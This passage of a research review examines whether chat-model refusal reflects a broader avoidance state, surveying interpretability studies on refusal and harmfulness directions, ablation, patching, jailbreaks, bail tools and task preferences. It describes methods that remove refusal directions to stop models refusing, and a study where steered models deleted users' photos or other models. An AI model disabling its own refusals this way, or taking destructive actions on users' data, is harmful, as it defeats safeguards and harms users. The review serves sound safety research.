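That experiment is more convincing with several independent directions. A single direction might have a broad effect only because it also represents the recognition of harm, but several independent directions are less likely to all do so. It would be good evidence for a unified state if each direction that weakened refusal also weakened the other forms of avoidance. If they weakened only refusal, they would look like several ways of controlling that one behaviour. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found aren't ideal for this test, because their search penalised side effects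 and may have missed directions with broader effects.

### "Do not comply" or a way of writing refusals?

The shared core that Joad and colleagues report could be a general state of not complying that several kinds of reason can trigger. It could also be a mechanism that produces similar wording, since most refusals start with an apology or "I can't" whatever the reason.

The differences in style somewhat favour the first of these. The shared mechanism can produce the same rise in refusals with moral objections, claims of inability or requests for more context, so the refusals seem to have something more abstract than a stock sentence in common. Still, nearly all of the paper's example refusals include some form of "I can't", so the common part could be an opening that other features then complete.

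Instructed refusals are a problem for both interpretations. A model told to refuse everything writes much the same sentences as one refusing a harmful request, but removing the safety direction hardly affects the instructed refusals. The model can therefore produce those sentences without the direction, and any state of not complying that the direction represents does not extend to every refusal. The direction seems to control refusals that result from judging the request, not those given on command. It covers more kinds of judgement in some models than in others, as the difference between Qwen and Gemma shows.

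Even a general state of not complying need not be a state of avoidance. A shop assistant declines to sell alcohol to a child because that sale should be avoided, but declines to sell bread when there is none left simply because the sale is impossible. If the same features are active when a model is asked to write malware and when it is asked to translate a missing file, they have more to do with whether the model will answer than with any danger in answering. Saying that the model avoids a bad answer in both cases stretches "avoidance" to cover almost any reason for not answering.

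Researchers could separate an avoidance state from the wording of refusals by letting a model decline without writing a sentence. The model might press a button to skip a request, or answer each request with a number, where one number means "no". If the shared features were also active before these choices, and changing the features changed the choices, the features would represent something more general than the wording of a refusal.

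## Whether refusing is separate from recognising harm

In Frijda's theory, a person becomes ready to flee a fire because they judge it dangerous. An integrated avoidance state in a chat model would need a similar link, with recognising harm causing the refusal. Arditi and colleagues couldn't examine that link in their 2024 experiment because harm and refusal nearly always occurred together in the requests they used. To separate the two, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

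### Two points in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmless requests that models refused and harmful requests that they answered. They tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a financial trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment with a company. Models refuse nearly everything in the usual datasets of harmful requests, so the researchers also searched a broader dataset, covering 44 kinds of harm, for requests the models would answer.

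They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the request and again just before the reply, after a few fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends. The model has processed the whole request by the first point, so the markers add no information about it.

At each point, let μ be the average activation over harmful requests that the model refused, and ν the average over harmless ones that it answered. The researchers scored any other activation h by

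s = cos(h, μ) − cos(h, ν)

which is positive if h is more similar to μ. A harmful request that the model answers should have a positive score if activations group by harm, and a negative score if they group by refusal. In all three models, the average scores changed sign between the two points:

| Request | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, but the model answers it | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
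| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations group mainly by harm at the end of the request and by refusal just before the reply. Similar wording could explain some of the grouping at the end of the request, because the average for harmless requests included XSTest questions that the models answered, and the refused XSTest questions would resemble those. But wording alone doesn't explain why the same refused questions were closer to the refused harmful requests by the time the reply began, since their wording hadn't changed.

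Zhao and colleagues then subtracted ν from μ at each point, which gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction before the reply. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Steering harmless requests along either direction caused refusals. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models.

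Recognising harm can therefore cause refusal, as an appraisal should, though in some models it may not be enough. The harmfulness directions also varied more with the kind of harm than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm. The equivalent figure for the refusal direction was 0.89. Recognising different kinds of harm therefore seems to lead to much the same preparation for refusing, which is more evidence of the fan-in that both readings predict.

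### The reply-inversion test

Both directions can make a model refuse, so refusals alone don't show whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm should make the model say yes. They took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

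An unsteered model correctly answers "No". If steering makes the model represent the request as harmful, its answer should switch to "Certainly", but if steering only pushes it towards refusal-style replies, its answer should stay "No".

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally did not. With harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness changed the answer to "No", but steering away from refusal did not.

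An unchanged "No" is ambiguous by itself, because the refusal direction might have made the request seem more harmful while also pushing the model towards saying "No", and the second effect might have been stronger. But steering harmless requests away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly", which falsely affirmed that the requests were harmful. If the refusal direction represented harm, this steering should have made the requests seem even safer and kept the answer at "No". The result is good evidence that, in this task, the direction affected the kind of reply and had little effect on whether the model represented the request as harmful.

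This also helps explain why the model refused to describe the benefits of yoga. If steering along the refusal direction doesn't generally make harmless requests seem harmful to a model, this one probably didn't refuse because it represented yoga as dangerous. The reason it gave more likely followed from the decision to refuse.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because the researchers applied the two directions to different sets of tokens. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to the whole prompt, including the question and the markers before the reply. It could therefore affect the preparation of the answer more directly. Still, its weak effect on the request alone fits the idea that refusal comes later.

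The researchers also worded the added question differently for different models, because these small models sometimes responded to the original request instead. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a September 2026 preprint by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, tried the harmfulness half of the test on newer models. Steering changed 33% of the answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It changed 23% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B at first, but none in a repeat that compared it with random directions of the same size. The evidence that this direction controls judgements of harm is therefore stronger for some models than for others.

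"Harmfulness" may also be too broad a name for what the direction represents. Zhao and colleagues used the harm scores to detect harmful text. In Qwen2, the scores detected 75% of the harmful requests that persuasive rewording had led the model to answer. On a separate collection of text, much of which didn't consist of clear requests, they identified only 39.5% of the hateful passages. Adding a few examples from that collection to the harmful average raised the figure to 91.9%. So the original direction represented something like "a harmful request of a familiar kind", and an avoidance state that depended on it could miss a lot of harmful text.

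### How much moral content affects refusal

A model can represent much more about right and wrong than whether a request is harmful. For example, it might represent that a story involves betrayal or that somebody has been treated unfairly. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal depends on this wider moral content. The main causal test used one model, OLMo-3 7B, whose developer has released versions from several stages of training.

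The test needed moral directions, which came from comparing the model's activations on morally loaded and neutral text. The text was taken from stories about everyday choices, fables, and statements about ordinary conduct. Another direction separated cases where the model was about to approve of something from cases where it was about to disapprove. Activity along this direction served as a measure of moral judgement, just as activity along the refusal direction did for refusal.

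The method is called patching. Suppose one request asks for help embezzling from an employer and a matching request asks for help managing the employer's money honestly. The researcher runs the model on both and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. If refusal depends on information in the copied part, activity along the refusal direction should change.

Copying everything gives the largest change to compare with. The researcher then copies only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen set of k directions, and computes

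R(k) = change from copying k directions ÷ change from copying everything

In the first 23 pairs, copying everything changed the refusal measure by 0.083. Copying only the part along the moral directions changed it by 0.028 (34% as much), and copying only the part along the harmfulness direction changed it by 0.026 (31% as much). Copying three random directions changed it by less than 0.001.

Reblitz-Richardson later added 19 pairs and repeated the test with larger and larger sets of moral directions:

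| Moral directions copied | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The effect on moral judgement kept growing as more directions were added to the set, while the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. The harmfulness direction alone had 33% of the full effect on refusal in the larger sample, so adding other moral content seemed to gain nothing. The preprint concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal, and that moral judgement depends on much wider content.

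This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The harmfulness direction accounts for about a third of the change in refusal, so most of the change comes from something that neither it nor the moral directions capture. Differences in topic or wording between the twins might explain some of it. The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain. The preprint reports one measure of it as 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and estimates that a clear answer would need about 140 pairs. The test also measured activity along directions rather than refusals themselves, which were rare. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a set graded by harmful intent.

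Ablation suggests that OLMo-3 doesn't need the refusal direction to judge right and wrong. Removing the direction lowered the model's refusals from 25% to zero on one set of borderline and harmful requests, but its accuracy on 48 moral dilemmas fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of about one dilemma. In another set of tests on the same model, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79 after ablation.

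Removing the refusal direction in a different way made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmful requests that it had previously answered, and answer 17 that it had previously refused. Moral judgement again barely changed. However, removing the *judgement* direction in the same way made the model refuse 12 more requests and answer no extra ones. Judgement and refusal may therefore influence each other in OLMo-3, or both directions may lie close to something else that controls refusal.

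Even if refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, this isn't much evidence against an integrated avoidance state. Someone running from a fire is responding to danger, whether or not they think anyone did wrong by starting it. A person with a phobia may respond to a specific cue, such as a spider, and still show every sign of fear. The breadth of an avoidance state depends on the range of things it changes, which the patching test didn't measure because it looked at what changes refusal.

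### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the opposite result. Copying moral directions had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% on moral judgement. Copying the harmfulness direction alone had 59% of the full effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on a wide range of moral content. When Reblitz-Richardson patched OLMo-3 at the same depth, the figures were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgement. OLMo's refusal was still less sensitive to moral content than Llama's, but the gap between its two figures was small at that depth.

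Ablation also affected Llama differently. Removing the refusal direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 47.5% and its accuracy on the moral dilemmas from 75% to about 60%. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. A weaker ablation lowered accuracy by 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%, so the drop in accuracy can't be a result of Llama refusing less.

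This resembles the damage to moral judgement that Siu and colleagues found in other small models, and it also counts against a strict version of the narrow reading. But if Llama's refusal depends on broad moral content, a direction computed from its refusals could include some of that content. That would be enough to explain the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama has a single state that produces both judgements and avoidance.

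At one stage of processing in Llama, copying in harmful content reliably raised the refusal measure, but copying in harmless content did not reliably lower it. Earlier in the network, harmless content did lower it. The simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that refusal was already determined by the later stage, not that it persisted like an emotion that is easy to start and hard to stop.

The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are inconclusive. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, copying moral directions produced 54% of the full effect on refusal, while copying only the harmfulness direction produced 38%. This suggests that refusal depends partly on wider moral content, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal responded less than judgement did.

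The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it replies, and changing that reasoning could change whether it refused. When Reblitz-Richardson began the reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused all seven requests tested. When the reasoning began with an argument that a harmful request was harmless, the model answered six of ten requests, and five of ten in a repeat of the test.

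Refusal could still reflect an avoidance state even if an argument can stop it, because an avoidance state that depends on appraisal should change when the appraisal does. A frightened person, for example, calms down on learning that the bang was a balloon. But the inserted arguments may have worked without changing any appraisal, since a model tends to continue text in the way it begins. The samples are also small, and the evidence that GPT-OSS's refusals depend mainly on harm is only a correlation between directions.

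GPT-OSS is also an exception to the original finding. Among attempts to stop its refusals with a single direction that kept its replies coherent, the most successful stopped only 4% of refusals. A model that reasons at length may have many opportunities to refuse, and these may not all depend on the same quantity.

### Recognising harm in one language and refusing in another

Chat models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a less common language. A model might fail to recognise the harm in the second language, or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, August 2026) investigated this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the main languages of India. The study compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

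They computed a harmfulness direction for each language. In the model's middle layers, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with each other. So the model represented harm in nearly the same way in all six languages, although the signal was stronger in English.

The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to this direction in every layer and was largest in the final layers. Sarvam-30B therefore seems to recognise harm partway through the network and produce the refusal near the end. This fits the two stages that Zhao and colleagues found, although they separated the stages by position in the prompt and Kompella and Mahajan separated them mainly by layer.

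Recognising harm and refusing are connected. Steering Sarvam-30B along the harmfulness direction throughout each reply made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered in Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless requests. Steering along a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases.

Steering for a single pass through the network, which produces one token, had no such effect. It made refusal words more likely in nearby layers, but the increase disappeared before the output. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model reaches a refusal over the course of writing its reasoning and answer. This bears on the integrated reading, because an emotional state should also influence behaviour over time. But the researchers kept renewing the steering, so the result doesn't show that any state would have persisted without it.

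They also found that one group of components in the last layer raised the probability of refusal, while the attention component lowered it. When the researchers weakened the attention component, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only one of 35 harmless ones. In many of the harmful cases, recognising harm had apparently brought the model close to refusing, but something late in the network had kept it from doing so.

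A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar arrangement of opposing components and also answered harmful requests more often in Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%). The claim that refusal develops as the model writes is based only on Sarvam-30B, because the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B without written reasoning.

### Whether refusal begins before post-training

How a model learns to refuse affects what the refusal direction might be connected to. A model that learns it from human writing may also learn what tends to accompany refusal there, such as reluctance, disapproval and attempts to warn people. If post-training instead creates refusal almost from scratch by rewarding one kind of reply, the direction is more likely to control only refusal.

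In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and the chat models built on them refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

Kissane and colleagues also moved refusal directions between base and chat models. Steering the base models with a direction from either version made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the chat model's direction from the base model greatly reduced its refusals. The researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

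A reader objected that these might not be pure base models, because their training text could include replies from chat assistants. The researchers acknowledged that they knew little about Gemma's and Qwen's training data. Their third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained mostly on text that predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly, but removing a refusal direction did little to stop it. Adding its own direction often produced claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. In a comment, the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection, refused 13% of the harmful requests, though it often wrote nonsense.

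Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through its training and came to a different conclusion. The moral directions formed during pretraining, when the model was learning only to predict text. Their cosine similarity with their final pretraining form was already 0.869 early in that stage and reached 0.999 by the end. But the finished chat model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model.

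The preprint calls this a weak precursor. The similarity between unrelated directions with a comparable spread would rarely exceed 0.07, so the base model had a little in common with the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 versions of the model, even as the base model's own direction settled into its final form, so the two did not converge late in pretraining.

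The contrast between 0.999 and 0.155 is a little unfair, because the first figure compares stages within pretraining and the second compares a model before and after post-training. A better comparison is the moral directions' similarity across post-training, which was 0.757, still far higher than 0.155.

Differences between the models could explain part of the disagreement. OLMo-3 might resemble LLaMA 1, in which directions transferred poorly between the base and chat versions, more than it resembles Gemma or Qwen. But chat transcripts in the training text are unlikely to explain such a difference, since OLMo-3 is recent and was presumably also trained on text from after ChatGPT's release.

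The methods also measured different things. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a direction changed behaviour, whereas the figure of 0.155 measures the angle between two directions. Cheng and colleagues found that directions with low similarity can have the same effect. So a direction from OLMo-3's chat model might work well in its base model, even though the angle between the two models' directions is wide.

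The refusal direction computed for a base model may mainly represent whether a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson computed it from harmful and harmless requests, immediately before the reply, where a chat model prepares its answer. A base model has had little training to prepare an answer there. The base model's direction also overlapped more with the moral directions than the chat model's did (0.33 against 0.14), which supports this interpretation. If the base model's direction mostly represents harm, its low similarity to the later refusal direction is another sign that harm and refusal are separate, but weaker evidence about when refusal began.

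Differences in methods and definitions together seem enough to explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle it. Researchers could transfer refusal directions between OLMo-3's base and chat versions, as Kissane and colleagues did with other models, and measure the angles in Gemma and Qwen. If the directions transferred in OLMo-3, both findings could be true of one model. If not, the models probably acquire refusal in different ways.

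Either outcome would provide only limited evidence about the two readings, because an innate response can be as narrow as a startle blink, and a learned fear of traffic can affect everything a person does near a road. An early origin would make a connection to other kinds of avoidance more plausible, but researchers would still need to find that connection.

### A detached switch or a blocked impulse

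A model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. This may be because refusal is a separate mechanism that researchers can disconnect from the model's knowledge. The model may also be like a person who sees danger but whose impulse to escape is blocked.

The second comparison covers two different cases. If the woman who smells smoke in the cinema stays in her seat, she may have taken the drug that removes fear, or she may be terrified but unable to stand because she has broken her leg. With a broken leg, she would still shout, phone for help or grab the person beside her, because her avoidance is intact and the injury has removed only one way of acting on it.

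Removing the refusal direction might eliminate an integrated avoidance state, which would mean the direction carries that state. Or it might only block refusal while an avoidance state remains elsewhere in the model, which would make the direction a narrow output switch. Intact recognition of harm is compatible with both cases, and also with a model that has no avoidance state at all.

Appraisal also involves more than recognition, because it depends on what someone cares about. A model could represent harm without caring about it, much as a librarian can know which books are violent. The steering results show that the harm signal influences refusal, but not that it would lead the model to avoid harm in any other way.

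Some experiments suggest that a tendency to refuse can remain when a model complies. Zhao and colleagues trained models further so that they accepted harmful requests, but the models' harm scores for these requests hardly changed. Just before the reply, the models' activations for harmful requests they now answered still differed from those for harmless requests. Adding this difference to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse them.

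The late component that holds back refusal in Sarvam-30B also suggests that refusing is separate from recognising harm. So does *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, which found that steering a model towards a compliant character suppressed refusal late in the network. The refusals returned when researchers removed the part of the activation suppressing them. This suppression resembles the restrained emotions Frijda described in people.

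These three studies found a suppressed refusal, but that doesn't establish a suppressed state of avoidance, because even a simple device can have one part that pushes towards an action and another that holds it back. A thermostat one degree short of turning on the heating isn't suppressing an urge. A suppressed state of avoidance would have other effects while the model was complying, and none of the studies looked for them.

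A commenter under *Base LLMs refuse too* who had tested models for dangerous capabilities reported that models sometimes seemed reluctant even after they had stopped refusing. The commenter said they gave weaker answers than further training could get from them, mainly on extreme subjects such as mass killing, but offered no measurements. If the pattern is real, the models could be avoiding these subjects without refusing, or the method used to get past the refusal could have made their answers worse.

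A more careful test would measure the model's other ways of avoiding harm after researchers remove the refusal direction. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What happens to other avoidance when the refusal direction is removed |
| --- | --- |
| The direction carries an avoidance state | It becomes less common |
| The model has an avoidance state, but the direction controls only refusal | It continues and may become more common, as the model uses other means |
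| Separate mechanisms produce each kind of caution | It continues at about the same rate |

An increase in the alternatives would be the most telling result, because a model that is trying to avoid something should use other means when it can't refuse. But the increase could also occur because a model that has stopped refusing has more opportunities to leave a conversation or include a warning. Researchers should therefore offer the alternatives before the model can refuse, and compare harmful requests with ones that it normally declines because a file is missing. If removing refusal made the model leave both kinds of conversation more often, the most likely explanation would be that leaving is a general substitute for refusing. An increase only for harmful requests would be better evidence that the model was still trying to avoid harm.

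## Whether refusal goes together with other ways of avoiding

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) came close to running this test in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*. They gave chat models, including some whose refusal direction had been removed, a way to leave a conversation and recorded when the models used it. If refusal is one expression of a general avoidance state, the models without a refusal direction should also have left less often. Fish works at Anthropic and Ensign was on its fellowship programme, but the study covered models from many developers.

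### Three ways to leave

The researchers compared three methods for letting a model leave a conversation. The *bail tool* is a function that the model can call, and the *bail string* is a fixed phrase that it can write at any time. The researchers explained the tool or the string to the model in instructions before the conversation. For the *bail prompt*, they waited until the model had replied, then inserted a message to announce a well-being check and ask whether the model wanted to continue or switch to a new conversation. They deleted this exchange afterwards.

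With all three methods, the researchers told the model that its choice wouldn't affect the current conversation, so the model gave up nothing by leaving, whereas a mouse that stops eating gives up food. The study can therefore show when a model would choose to leave, but not whether leaving takes priority over something else it is trying to do.

The first tests used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from ShareGPT, a set of 95,000 chats that users had posted online. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4-32B) replied to each user message in turn, with the original conversation up to that point as context. The share of conversations in which a model bailed at least once ranged from 0.29% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

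Ensign and colleagues think these rates are overestimates. One reason is that some apparent bails were misunderstandings. A model that had been translating a user's text might treat the bail prompt as more text to translate, or mistake it for a document that the user had forgotten to attach. Such misunderstandings accounted for 1,852 of the 8,319 cases (22%) in which Qwen seemed to bail from a WildChat conversation.

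The other problem is that the conversations contained another model's replies. In a separate test, models were up to four times as likely to leave after a reply by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as after their own. Correcting for both problems lowers the estimates to between 0.06% and 7%.

GPT-4 answered most of the prompts in that test with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and other models often left after seeing this sentence, for reasons the researchers didn't understand. GPT-3.5's more varied replies had a similar effect, so the sentence can't be the whole explanation. Still, reading a refusal may make a model more likely to leave, even if another model wrote it. If refusing and leaving tend to occur in the same conversations, the text of the refusal could be the reason.

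### How leaving relates to refusing

Qwen left conversations for many reasons besides harm. Ensign and colleagues sorted the WildChat conversations it left by type of situation, including abuse, disgusting topics, emotional intensity, requests for images it couldn't make, and users who insisted that they were the assistant. It sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake.

The researchers built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories, from these situations and an existing list of harmful requests. They gave each message to each model ten times per method. The median bail rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models.

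About 90% of BailBench consists of harm-related requests, which developers train chat models to refuse, yet the typical model rarely left the conversation. So refusing a request evidently doesn't mean a model will leave whenever it can. This doesn't refute the integrated reading, because leaving may take a stronger state than refusing, just as the mice needed stronger stimulation to run than to freeze.

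A model can also refuse a request but have a reason to stay in the conversation. When a user asked for help hiding the evidence of a bomb in a crowded building, the model refused but didn't leave. Ensign and colleagues explain that by staying, it could protect people by talking the user out of the plan. If that is right, the model was choosing the action that would best prevent harm, as Frijda's theory would predict. However, they designed such requests to make models refuse without leaving, and they didn't test their explanation.

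Across models, the researchers found no clear relationship between how often a model refused BailBench requests and how often it left, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. This was a weak test of the integrated reading, because which requests a model left varied substantially between the three methods of leaving. Measures of leaving that differ this much can't all correlate closely with a measure of refusing, even if a single state influences all of them.

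A strong correlation would not have settled the question either. A developer that wants a cautious model may train it to refuse and, perhaps unintentionally, also make it quicker to leave conversations. The two tendencies would then be correlated across models even if they shared no internal state.

Models left without refusing in 0–13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and the method. On BailBench, the rate was below 2% for most models and at most 10%, except for one model that left almost everything, including many harmless conversations. Separate mechanisms for refusing and leaving would produce such cases, but so would a single state that can lead to either action.

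In a control experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, to check whether having any tool available changed its behaviour. Qwen began using the tool to avoid answering. In one case, it wrote that calling the tool would let it sidestep the issue without giving unwanted details.

Qwen's behavior resembles that of the woman in the burning building who finds another way out, since presumably nobody trained it to avoid questions by generating random words. But it also casts doubt on whether the bail tool measures wanting to leave. If Qwen will use any tool in place of an answer, calling the bail tool may be just another way of refusing.

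### When the refusal direction is gone

To see what happens when a model can't easily refuse, Ensign and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-8B that other people had published after removing the refusal direction. These versions did refuse less. The rate of bails without refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but only for some versions and some methods.

This looks like the increase in alternatives that would suggest a blocked state of avoidance. But the researchers couldn't observe these bails directly, because a model that calls the bail tool may write nothing else. They measured refusals in separate runs without an exit, and estimated for each request

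bails without refusal ≈ P(no refusal) × P(bail)

before averaging over requests. This estimate can rise even if the model leaves no more often than before, as an invented example shows:

| | Refuses | Bails | Estimated bails without refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 90% | 20% | 10% × 20% = 2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 10% | 20% | 90% × 20% = 18% |

In the real experiment, the altered model with the 31% estimate must have bailed in at least 31% of trials, because the estimate can't be higher than the bail rate. The median for open models is 3.9%, so a real increase is plausible. But the original Qwen3-8B may already have bailed often, mainly on requests that it also refused.

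The result depended on the method. With the bail prompt, bail rates fell in two of the three altered versions. The formula can't explain this fall, because fewer refusals raise the estimate. A general avoidance state could explain it, since removing that state should reduce both bailing and refusing.

Ensign and colleagues suggest another explanation. The requests people use to find a refusal direction would often make a model leave the conversation too, so removing the direction may also remove part of what leads to leaving. They add that this effect might be weaker for the tool and the string, which the model learns about before the conversation starts.

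The text of the conversation could also explain why altered models leave less often. The bail prompt comes after the model's reply, and an altered model has usually just helped with the request, so it has no refusal to read. Reading a refusal may make models more likely to leave. Researchers could check this by giving the original and altered models the same reply before asking whether they want to leave.

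The tool and the string, by contrast, are alternatives to refusing within the same reply. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time, leaves 4% of the time and helps 16% of the time. If removing the direction eliminates the refusals and the other two keep their proportions, the model will leave 20% of the time and help 80% of the time. It leaves five times as often because the probabilities still have to add up to 100%. The model could therefore leave more often without wanting to avoid the request, whereas a person who can't say no might walk out because they still want to avoid it.

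An increase in bailing with the tool or string and a decrease with the bail prompt could both occur with or without a general avoidance state. The experiment shows that removing the refusal direction changes bailing, which counts against the strictest form of the narrow reading. However, the altered versions may have differed from the original in other ways, and the comparison didn't include a version with a random direction removed.

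Jailbreaks, messages designed to get past a model's refusals, had a similar effect. The rate of bails without refusal reached 34% in two Qwen models, compared with 0–2% normally. But models often leave conversations that contain a jailbreak, so the increase doesn't show what happens when refusal alone is missing.

The researchers also interviewed altered models about imaginary situations. These models tended to describe themselves as tools for providing information and to defend the user's right to decide, whereas the altered models in the 2024 experiment still said they would reject harmful requests. Changing how a model describes its role would be a broader effect than a switch should have, but the interviews were informal, and a model that has just helped with something may be justifying its answer.

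### Choosing between tasks

A model can also avoid harm by choosing a different task. Anthropic examined this in a 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, before releasing the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reports that the model strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), an independent study, describes Anthropic's welfare research on the Claude 4 models as qualitative.

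Anthropic later used a more systematic method for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of that assessment, reports that the company compared pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model preferred it. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

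Anthropic has continued to assess task preferences in newer models. *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of the company's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, lists these preferences among the topics.

Harm therefore influences which tasks these models choose as well as what they refuse. One avoidance state could explain both. But a model might also choose a harmless task because it expects to refuse the harmful one, or because it recognises harm and has learned a separate response to it in each setting. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change the refusal direction and have the models choose again. Only Anthropic can do this, because the models are closed.

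The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, used models' choices to estimate how good or bad different interactions were for them. Fortune (2026) reported that the study covered 56 models. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), these scores correlated with how often models pressed a stop button when they had one. Zero separates the interactions that the Center for AI Safety counts as good for a model from those it counts as bad:

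| Interaction | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Help with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Low-quality web text written for search engines | −1.17 |
| A user in crisis | −1.34 |
| An attempted jailbreak | −1.63 |

Models' preference scores for writing low-quality web text were about as low as for helping with fraud, though a chat model will normally write such text. Conversations with users in crisis scored even lower, and developers don't generally want a model to abandon those users. So the low-scoring activities overlap with what models refuse, but extend well beyond it.

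This is some evidence against the idea that the refusal direction represents a general wish to get away. If it did, a dull request should produce some activity along the direction even when the model complies, and removing the direction should make the model less likely to press the stop button on dull work. Neither would happen if the direction only switched refusal on or off.

Researchers could test these predictions in open models. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, describes simple detectors that the Center for AI Safety team trained to estimate the value of an interaction from the activations of 12 models. The detectors predicted the models' preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a calculation based directly on the choices. Removing the refusal direction and measuring both the detectors' estimates and the models' choices would show how much each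 depends on that direction.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 models along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other text. The steered models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. Random directions of the same size had much less effect. The refusal direction would need a comparable test, with a choice that doesn't involve writing a refusal.

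### Ending abusive conversations

In the 2025 assessment, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 the ability to end conversations with simulated users, and the model tended to end harmful ones. Anthropic reported that the model ended conversations and showed apparent distress mainly when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after it had repeatedly refused and tried to change the subject. In August 2025, the company gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the same ability in its consumer chat products.

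When the model in Anthropic's product refuses first and leaves the conversation later, this is poor evidence that an avoidance state is growing stronger. Anthropic tells the model to leave only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, and not to leave if someone might be in immediate danger. A model that follows these instructions will refuse before it leaves, whatever its internal states are like.

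Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a clearer example of a model ending conversations because a rule required it. Ensign and colleagues cite a copy of its hidden instructions, under which it had to stop responding and end the conversation whenever it was in a confrontation with a user. Anthropic's tests with simulated users are more informative than either product, but they show only that refusing and leaving occurred in the same conversations.

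*Section 5*, another summary of Claude Mythos Preview's assessment, reports that in interviews the model consistently raised the concern that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has no tool for ending a conversation. This concern could reflect a preference about leaving conversations, or it could come from the documents interviewers gave the model, which included internal papers and a draft of the assessment.

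### Interrupting a task

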